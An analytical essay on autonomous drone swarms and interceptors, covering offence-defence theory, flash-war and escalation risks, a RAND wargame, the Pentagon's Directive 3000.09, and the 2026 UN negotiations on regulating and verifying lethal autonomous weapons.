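Suppose a country keeps 2,000 interceptor drones with a range of 15 kilometres in concrete launchers 40 kilometres behind its border. Its neighbour can see that they cannot reach the border. If the drones instead have a range of 200 kilometres and warheads that pierce armour, the neighbour has to trust the owner's promise that software will keep them from crossing the border, and the owner could change that software overnight.

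This removes one of the benefits that Jervis expected. He assumed that peaceful states would have time to respond because an aggressor needs time to build offensive weapons and can rarely hide the work. A software change takes little time and can't be seen in photographs.

*When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) contrasts defensive realists, who think a state may be able to read a rival's intentions from its forces, with offensive realists, who think aggressors have too much reason to disguise their intentions. Software strengthens the offensive realists' view. A government that wants to reassure its neighbours would do better to build the limits into hardware, with short ranges, small warheads and fixed launchers. These limits make the swarm less useful, though, especially if the enemy attacks somewhere else.

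### Lanchester's square law

Whether defending is easier than attacking depends partly on numbers. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War how numbers affect a battle in which everyone can shoot at everyone else. Let *A* be the number of attacking drones and *D* the number of defending drones. Each attacker destroys α defenders a minute, and each defender destroys β attackers a minute. The losses are then:

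d*A*/d*t* = −β*D* and d*D*/d*t* = −α*A*

It follows that β*D*² − α*A*² stays the same throughout the battle. The sides are evenly matched if β*D*² = α*A*². For 100 defenders to match 200 attackers, β × 10,000 must equal α × 40,000, so each defender has to be four times as effective as each attacker.

The larger side has two advantages, since it fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets to destroy. If the drones were equally effective, the 200 attackers would destroy all 100 defenders and have about 173 left (the square root of 200² − 100²).

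The law assumes that every drone is within range of every enemy drone and switches to a new target as soon as it destroys its current one. It also assumes that neither side sends reinforcements and that each drone destroys enemy drones at a constant rate.

Ukraine's interceptors don't fight the way the square law assumes. An interceptor that rams its target can destroy only one drone, and the Shahed it is chasing doesn't shoot back. If each interceptor succeeds 80% of the time, 100 of them destroy about 80 attackers and 200 destroy about 160, so doubling the interceptors doubles the number of attackers destroyed instead of quadrupling it. An interceptor that already hits 80% of the time and can hit only once also can't become four times as effective. The square law better fits reusable drones that shoot at one another, like the rival teams of gunslingers that Robert Marks imagined.

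Where Lanchester's square law applies, a defender who has to spread out is at a disadvantage. Suppose each side has 200 equally good drones, but the defender has two power stations to protect and puts 100 drones at each. The attacker sends all 200 to the first station and wins with about 173 left. It then sends those to the second station and wins again with about 141 left, having lost about 59 drones and destroyed 200.

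### What happens as both sides build more

The attacker in this example wins by choosing where to fight. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask whether that advantage lasts as both sides' forces grow. In their simplest model, a ground invasion, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly along the border. The attacker concentrates its troops in as few places as possible, but each place can hold only a limited number.

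Their example has ten possible points of attack, and attackers need more than a two-to-one advantage to break through at any of them. In the table, each point has room for 1,000 soldiers from each side, and the two armies are always the same size.

| Soldiers on each side | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 800 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 2 | 1,200 |
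| 3,000 | 300 | 3 | 1,200 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 4 | 800 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 5 | 0 |

When both sides' forces grow, the attacker benefits at first because the defender's line is still thin and has gaps to exploit. Later the defender benefits, because it can put enough troops at every point to stop the largest force that fits there. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in the search for software vulnerabilities, where a defender who finds nearly all the flaws leaves few for an attacker to use.

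Missile defence doesn't follow this pattern. If *A* missiles attack a ship that fires *D* missiles back, the expected number of hits is:

*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

Here *P* is the chance that a defensive missile hits its target, and *Q* is the chance that an attacking missile hits the ship if nothing stops it. Suppose *P* is 80% and *Q* is 100%. With 100 missiles on each side, 20 hit the ship. With 1,000 on each side, 200 do. The defender can't close the gaps by filling the sky with missiles, because the missiles would get in one another's way. Adding missiles equally to both sides therefore leaves the ship worse off.

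Garfinkel and Dafoe think drones might behave more like ground troops. Defending drones can hover in one place, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn, so a large enough swarm might fill the airspace around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "plausible but far from certain".

It is less plausible for the interceptors now in use, which destroy themselves on impact and so can't take on several attackers in turn. The autonomous battery at the power station let through about four of 100 drones. With ten times as many drones and interceptors, it would let through about 40, as the missile formula predicts. For now, growth on both sides probably favours the attacker, unless guns or microwave weapons do most of the defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe acknowledge that their result would matter less in that case.

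The model also covers only one round of fighting, so it leaves out any second wave that arrives after the first has worn the defenders down. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspected that extra rounds wouldn't usually change the pattern, but had not explored this in depth. They also don't claim that a stronger defence makes war less likely, and scholars still dispute whether it does.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best if defence has a large advantage, because they can then keep the peace with little military spending. They do worst if offence has a moderate advantage, because they pay for large forces and any wars they fight are also large. A very large offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be shorter and less costly. If swarms help attackers at first and defenders only later,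 the years in between could be expensive and dangerous even if the final result is stable.

### Flash wars

So far, every war has begun because somebody decided to attack. A war could also begin if two swarms reacted to each other in ways that neither government wanted.

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss, all within about half an hour, as trading programs reacted to one another. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a share if its price moves too fast. Paul Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no such safeguard, and warned of a "flash war". He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people can't intervene in milliseconds in the stock market either. CNAS (2021) adds that people may also find it harder to end a war if combat becomes too fast for them to control.

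Even very reliable drones would make mistakes if they met often enough. Suppose two countries keep swarms along a shared border, and their drones meet 50 times a day. In each encounter, each side has a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing by mistake. That makes 50 × 2 ÷ 10,000, or 0.01 mistaken attacks a day, which is about one every 100 days. The chance of a year without one is less than 3%. To average one mistaken attack every ten years, each side would need an error rate of about 1 in 365,000 encounters.

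The average assumes that errors are independent. Drones with identical software might go a year without a mistake and then make 20 on one foggy morning. That would be worse, because 20 attacks in an hour look deliberate.

If one defensive swarm fires on another by mistake, the outcome depends on how the swarms respond to fire. If each shoots back within two seconds, they can exchange 30 volleys in a minute, before an officer on either side has worked out who started it. If they withdraw and report the attack, only one drone is lost.

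Burgess Laird, a defence researcher, describes slower dangers in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). One side might reduce its attacks to signal that it wants to talk, and the other side's autonomous weapons might exploit the lull. A government that fears a sudden attack by such weapons might strike first.

Laird also imagines Russia invading the Baltic states around 2030. NATO sends swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, to help expel the invaders. Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks, so Moscow may think NATO is trying to disarm it, and may use its nuclear weapons before it loses them. Although NATO is defending its members, its swarms are destroying targets on Russian soil. Interceptors that stayed over the Baltic states would not create this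 fear.

### The RAND wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, from the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame that also tested how such a crisis might develop. Players representing China, the United States and American allies had large numbers of autonomous systems and could change how much autonomy those systems had. An article from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation recounts the game move by move.

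China first declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier, but the attack had little effect. Japan and the United States then held an exercise around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched.

China then followed its AI's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players couldn't see the point, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarine warfare and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China retaliated with a missile attack on the allied fleets. The fleets withdrew after taking casualties, and China declared victory. The American players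 said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

RAND found that players used the autonomy settings to signal resolve, and concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. But the sequence of events in the Sasakawa article looks less like a stock-market crash than that conclusion suggests. The Americans misunderstood a blockade that an AI had recommended, and players on both sides made several of the most important choices between moves. The article attributes the escalation to the difficulty of understanding the machines' reasoning and the low psychological barrier to attacking something unmanned.

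The ships' missile defences were the most clearly defensive autonomous weapons in the game, and switching them to full autonomy provoked no attack. This is mildly encouraging for air defence, but one event in one game is weak evidence. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, warn that researchers run most wargames only a few times, can't control all the variables and recruit players who lean towards action.

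CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a more controlled test, a randomised trial using crisis simulations in 2023. Not knowing what a rival's algorithms could do raised the risk of escalation only after fighting had begun. If that is right, autonomous weapons may be more likely to make a small clash worse than to start a war by accident.

### How to keep a clash small

Stock exchanges can use circuit breakers to halt all trading because every order passes through them, but two armies have no such shared system. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law still recommends that armed forces learn from circuit breakers, and each side can install its own, such as the interceptor battery's cap of twelve launches. The danger is that an enemy could sacrifice twelve cheap drones to switch off the defence.

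Requiring a person to approve retaliation, but not interception, avoids this problem. The swarm can keep shooting down whatever flies at the power station, but it may not strike across the border without approval. Waiting for approval does the defender little harm, because a launch site or an airfield will usually still be there in half an hour, whereas an incoming drone must be stopped within seconds. The main exception is a mobile launcher, which can drive away in that time. Letting it escape is a real loss, but probably a smaller one than starting a war because of a software fault.

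Geographic limits reduce the number of mistakes. If both countries keep their swarms ten kilometres back from the border, encounters might fall from 50 a day to one a day. At the same error rate, a false attack would happen about once every 14 years. However, the defender would intercept attackers later and leave a strip of its own land less protected.

A hotline between the two governments is too slow to stop an exchange that lasts a minute, but one government can use it afterwards to tell the other that its drones malfunctioned and that it has grounded them. The other government may not believe this, so the call works best if the two have already discussed what their systems do. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an "Autonomous Incidents Agreement", modelled on the Cold War agreement about incidents at sea, as a forum for sharing such information. It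 also argues that leaders have good reasons to avoid automatic escalation, because they want to remain free to choose their response in a crisis. This argument is less reassuring about small drones than about nuclear launches, because an officer far below the head of government may choose the drones' settings.

### When nobody dies

A mistaken attack that destroys only a drone gives the other side less reason to retaliate. Sasakawa's article reports RAND's view that escalation is less likely, and miscalculation less harmful, when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting. The risk is greatest when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. In the wargame, the allies were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second.

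The allies' caution also left the initiative to China, which won. But the game's results don't distinguish the effect of the machines from the effect of the players' aims. China's players wanted to change the situation and the allies' players wanted to preserve it, so China would probably have moved first whatever weapons the two sides had.

Events in June 2019 support RAND's view. Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large unmanned surveillance aircraft. President Trump approved air strikes in response and then cancelled them, saying killing an estimated 150 people was not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. He would have found it much harder to hold back if the aircraft had carried a crew.

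But Iran might not have fired at a crewed aircraft. An Iranian commander said his forces had chosen to spare an American patrol plane flying nearby with 35 people on board. The absence of a crew may therefore have made the attack more likely and retaliation less likely. China's players in the wargame similarly attacked unmanned aircraft and an unmanned cargo ship, and the allies tolerated this until they sank the submarine. A series of attacks that each seem too minor to retaliate against can still lead to one that kills people.

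RAND found that crewed forces may deter better than unmanned ones. This is plausible, because an enemy has more reason to expect the United States to join a war after killing a hundred American soldiers in an allied country than after destroying a hundred American drones there. The difference matters most for a country that relies on a distant ally, since a country defending its own cities doesn't need to prove that it cares about them. But RAND also found that replacing crewed forces with unmanned ones may not look like a weaker commitment, so the effect may be small.

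The larger worry is that governments will start wars more readily if they expect to lose only machines. Fear of casualties restrains some leaders, particularly those who face elections, but has very little effect on others. Russia, for example, has continued its invasion of Ukraine even though hundreds of thousands of its soldiers have been killed or wounded. Autonomous weapons would therefore remove this restraint mainly from governments that are now reluctant to lose soldiers.

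This worry applies far more to the attacker than to the defender, because a country under invasion doesn't choose whether to go to war. Interceptors that can't leave their own territory do little to make an invasion easier, while a swarm that can capture a town helps an invading army much more by sparing it casualties that might have stopped it.

A war between machines would not necessarily stay bloodless. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that "people will have to suffer and die for wars to end", because governments are unlikely to surrender over lost equipment. If he is right, a defender that runs out of drones will have to surrender or fight on with soldiers.

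## What national rules and treaty proposals would allow

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the most detailed national policy on autonomous weapons, sets out what the weapons must be able to do and which ones senior officials must approve, but it doesn't prohibit any. The Red Cross and campaigners want a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons. In Geneva, Russia and the United States have so far blocked a commitment to write one.

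### The Pentagon's directive

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of the U.S. Department of Defense's policy, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but sets no minimum. Its testing rules are more definite. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator. A loitering drone given 40 minutes to find a tank in one valley may not continue into the next without an operator's input.

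Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials at two stages. Before formal development begins, the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research must agree, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before troops receive the weapon, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must approve it. A weapon must repeat both stages if its software, targets or surroundings change substantially. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need, but the Pentagon must tell Congress.

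Some weapons are exempt from the review. The most important exemption for air defence covers weapons that select only "materiel targets", meaning equipment, under an operator's supervision. These weapons may intercept sudden or saturating attacks on installations with people in them, or on crewed ships and vehicles. They can be located away from what they protect, as long as a network connects the two.

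The Phalanx fits this exemption, and so does an interceptor battery guarding a staffed power station. If the officer in charge switches the battery to automatic and goes to sleep, nobody is supervising it, so it needs senior approval. A battery guarding an unstaffed electrical substation also seems to need approval, which is odd, since a mistake there would endanger fewer people.

Another exemption covers supervised weapons that protect drones and uncrewed vessels on operations. It is looser than it looks because it omits the words "local defense" and doesn't require a sudden attack. An armed drone escorting a surveillance drone far inside enemy territory could perhaps select and destroy a radar without senior review. Neither exemption is limited to uncrewed targets, so both could also cover attacks on equipment with people inside.

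A swarm that hunts infantry gets no exemption. It can still enter service if the officials approve it.

### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision schedule. The memorandum's aims include removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapting commercial and open-source AI for military use, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego.

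A week later Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary. He asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if the revision shortened testing or limited the judgment of commanders and operators. His worry is reasonable, because the senior review is the directive's main chance to stop a dangerous weapon. But a faster review would make little difference to supervised interceptors, most of which already skip it. It would matter far more for weapons that attack people or search wide areas.

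The 90 days ended on 3 September. No revised directive appears to be public, so outsiders can still judge only the 2023 text.

Just Security calls for tighter definitions because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. CSIS would go further and treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. Reviews would then cover the software that finds a target and passes it to a launcher, which officials could miss if they reviewed each drone separately.

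### What the Red Cross and campaigners would prohibit

The ICRC would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and allow the rest to target only objects that are military by nature. It also supports a ban on using autonomous weapons if users can't anticipate and limit their effects in an attack.

Its ban on targeting people would cover developing the weapons as well as using them. One reason for the ban is that the weapons could be used outside war. Police forces might acquire them, and human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify them. Stuart Russell fears something similar once factories produce such weapons in large numbers.

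The limit on objects would let a drone select a purpose-built launch vehicle by itself, because that vehicle is military by nature, but not an ordinary lorry carrying attack drones, which is military only because of how soldiers are using it. Cheap attack drones can also be hard to classify. A Shahed is plainly a military object, whereas a hobby quadcopter with a grenade taped underneath began as a civilian one, though lawyers could argue that the grenade changes its nature. A treaty should settle the question, because interceptors will meet many such quadcopters.

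Stop Killer Robots, the main coalition of campaigners, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026). Its proposals overlap a great deal with the Red Cross's, since an officer can hardly control a weapon whose behaviour she can't predict. But a very predictable weapon that nobody can stop after launch might be allowed under the Red Cross's proposals and still be prohibited under the coalition's.

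### What the expert group adopted

The elements that the GGE adopted on 4 September 2026 are much weaker. They define the weapons broadly, by what a system "is capable of". Turkey's statement a few hours before adoption, recorded in the United Nations transcript, gives the best indication of how firmly the rest is worded. Turkey listed paragraphs that use the word "must", including most of the prohibitions and the duty to conduct legal reviews of new weapons, and said it understood "must" to refer only to obligations a state already has. The paragraph on human control was not on its list. The December 2025 draft used "should" for the measures on control.

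Negotiators removed several provisions before the text was final. The December draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems would have had states keep the weapons within "a defined perimeter" and use them only against military objects. The Red Cross complained in August that the restriction on targets had been removed. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text also dropped references to design and development, left out ethical considerations, and referred only to international humanitarian law instead of all international law. Austria told the other delegations that a few states had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

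Whether the text still bars weapons that change their own missions is less clear. Turkey's statement implies that it still covered mission parameters that evening. A week later, according to the United Nations transcript, France listed limits on how far a system may modify those parameters among the missing elements. Delegates may have cut the bar that night, or France may have wanted more detail. If the bar is gone, the text has lost one of its few safeguards that IHL doesn't already spell out.

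The known wording does not distinguish between people and tanks as targets. The Red Cross still called the August draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and Human Rights Watch said the same of the adopted text, presumably because negotiators could restore the missing rules.

### The view that existing law is enough

Russia, which sees no need for new restrictions, told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Turkey doesn't want the group's work to lead to a binding treaty. India warned against stigmatising new technology and asked for more time to deliberate. The United States proposed that states voluntarily tell one another how they apply the law, and wanted subgroups to work on particular legal and technical questions.

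These governments have a fair point. International humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so even without a new treaty, an army may not release a swarm in a town if the swarm can't distinguish soldiers from civilians.

But the law doesn't specify exactly how its duties apply when a machine chooses the target. Attack planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) examines this duty for autonomous weapons. If planners don't know which vehicle the drone will hit, they can't verify that vehicle. They could check that the area contains only enemy vehicles, or that the drone recognises tanks reliably, but lawyers may disagree about whether either check is enough.

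The American delegation said the group needed more time to explain how existing rules apply to these weapons. The delegation could still consider the rules adequate, but uncertainty about how they apply means that two governments could both promise to obey them and approve very different swarms.

### Four weapons compared

The table assumes that each weapon selects its own targets during a war.

| Rule | Ship's gun | Interceptor swarm | Anti-tank swarm | Swarm attacking infantry |
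|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, without senior review if supervised | Yes, without senior review if supervised and guarding a staffed site | Yes, normally after senior review | Yes, after senior review |
| Red Cross proposal | Yes, against missiles and military craft | Yes, though converted hobby drones are a grey area | Yes, if its effects are predictable and limited | No |
| Campaigners' proposal | Yes, under meaningful human control | Yes, under meaningful human control | Probably, under meaningful human control | No |
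| GGE elements of September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if used lawfully | Yes, if used lawfully |
| Existing law alone | Yes | Yes | Yes, if used lawfully | Yes, if used lawfully |

The condition "if used lawfully" is hard for the infantry swarm to meet, and the Red Cross doubts that any such weapon could do so reliably. Russia could accept the condition and still conclude that its own swarm meets it.

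Every proposal would allow the interceptor swarm, so the need to stop large drone attacks is not a good reason to oppose a treaty like the one the Red Cross suggests. It is less clear whether the proposals would allow the anti-tank swarm, because campaigners might object to killing the crews, and a swarm that searches a large area for hours would be hard to reconcile with any version of meaningful human control.

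### The November 2026 conference

Support for new rules had grown greatly by the time the CCW's parties met for their review conference on 16 November. At the previous conference, in December 2021, 40 countries were calling for new law, and Human Rights Watch blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking negotiations. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. By early September there were 76, including a majority of the CCW's parties (70 of 128).

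The United Nations General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had also passed a resolution in October calling on states to negotiate an instrument. The Red Cross, quoted by A News, says that 163 of the General Assembly's 193 members supported it. An instrument need not be legally binding, which may be why so many more states supported the resolution than the campaign for a treaty.

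Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Campaigners wanted a mandate to finish a protocol within one year, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that about 100 countries supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

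Besides those three, South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement, while Ukraine, China and Iran were among the countries that supported a new protocol or were ready to, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary of the Guardian's account. France had told the September meeting that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, so it either changed its mind or was willing to negotiate without committing to a binding result.

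Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia deliberately dragged out the talks, while the American delegation sought a statement everyone could accept. Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The Americans suggested taking five years. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that governments have negotiated treaties in 15 months.

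The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group will "develop" an instrument because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, used the word "elaborate". The group has two years and must also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol.

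Nakamitsu called this a significant achievement, and the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. It goes further than the 2021 conference, which told the group only to "consider proposals" over ten days of meetings. But Russia has given up very little, because the CCW still decides by consensus, so Russia can help write a text for two years and then refuse to make it binding.

### Whether anyone could check the software

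A treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and permits others would depend on what a weapon's software does, which is hard to inspect. The LITAVR interceptor that F-Drones demonstrated waits near its target until an operator presses a button. A programmer could probably remove that wait easily, and the drone would look the same afterwards.

Suppose inspectors visit a depot with 10,000 drones and find that every one requires human approval before it attacks. The next day, 100 technicians use laptops to install software that removes this requirement. At two minutes per drone, they would finish in less than three and a half hours. Inspectors would have to stay at the depot permanently to catch them, and the army could still change the software at the front.

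Governments are also reluctant to show anyone their code, partly because an enemy could use it to learn how to fool the weapon. Turkey said for the record that nothing in the September text should require states to share source code or training data. France said the text includes "verification measures", but the chair's summary mentions no inspections, so France may have meant the legal reviews that each state carries out on its own weapons.

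In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a way to check individual attacks without inspecting the software. Each army would keep a record of every attack, including what the operator saw and ordered, and would deposit a short code calculated from the record. If somebody later alleged that a machine had attacked people by itself, inspectors could ask for the record and check that it still matched its code. An altered record would not match. The scheme would make it hard to invent a human decision afterwards, but it wouldn't show that the operator had thought about the decision, and an army could leave an illegal attack out of its records.

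Wreckage also provides some evidence. Ukrainian investigators learned what the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia was looking for because its computer was unencrypted, but armies that want to hide a violation will encrypt their drones' computers.

Enforcement would therefore have to rely mostly on evidence collected after an attack, which is a serious weakness. The Soviet Union exploited a similar one in the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which has no inspectors, by running a huge secret programme for years after joining. The weakness is smaller for anti-personnel swarms than for germs in a laboratory, because a swarm is useful only if an army trains with it and uses it where others can see the results. But a government could still keep the software ready and install it on the first day of a war.

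### What blinding lasers suggest

In 1995 the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used them widely. A Chinese company had been offering one for sale, and the US Army had been developing a rifle-mounted laser until the Pentagon cancelled it that year. The protocol has no inspectors, but no army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale.

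This is encouraging, because it shows that a rule can evidently work even though soldiers have equipment they could misuse, a problem lasers share with drones. Armies own many range-finders and other lasers that can damage eyes, and the protocol allows them. It prohibits only weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness.

But armies gave up very little when blinding lasers were banned in 1995, because they had other ways to disable enemy soldiers and blinding them didn't win battles. An autonomous drone that keeps working under jamming is much more valuable, and Russia and Ukraine are already building drones with some of this ability. The laser ban is therefore better evidence for a narrow treaty on weapons that target people than for a ban on all autonomous weapons. Armies would give up more under even the narrow treaty than they did under the laser ban, because infantry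 are among the main targets of drones in Ukraine.

The convention has also become less productive. According to the Guardian, it has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That is roughly right, although its parties agreed in 2003 on duties to clear unexploded munitions.

### A treaty without the main military powers

Supporters of a ban could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as countries did to ban landmines and as Human Rights Watch suggested in 2021. They could also pursue one through the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, but the General Assembly adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3.

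Article 8 of the CCW, which Panama proposed exploring, may offer a partial way around the problem. It allows a majority of the parties to call a conference on a new protocol, and the 70 parties that supported negotiations in September would be enough. However, the conference would have to adopt the protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which probably means by consensus, so Russia could still block it at the end of negotiations.

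Several states that want negotiations don't want to move them to another forum. South Africa asked for a clear mandate to negotiate but warned that moving the talks would deepen divisions. South Korea argued that all the major states need to take part for the rules to be practical. Russia, which has a veto in the current forum and so benefits from keeping the talks there, said that discussing the subject in other forums would be counterproductive.

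The record of such treaties is mixed. More than 100 states have joined the 2008 ban on cluster bombs, which scatter small explosives over a wide area. Russia, Ukraine and the United States stayed out, and Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster bombs in the current war. But the last American manufacturer stopped making them in 2016, partly because of the political climate. A treaty on autonomous weapons might similarly discourage companies and investors in countries that don't join. Its members could also refuse to sell the weapons or to let them cross their territory, which would partly serve the purpose of Robert Trager's non-proliferation proposal.

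A treaty without Russia and the United States would do little to protect people from those countries' swarms. Its members would also have to weigh giving up weapons that Russia would keep. Under the Red Cross's proposal, a country on Russia's border could keep its interceptors and anti-tank swarms, and would give up only the swarms that attack infantry rather than all autonomous weapons. But Poland, Finland and the Baltic states have just left the landmine treaty to regain a weapon against infantry, so they would probably be among the last to sign.
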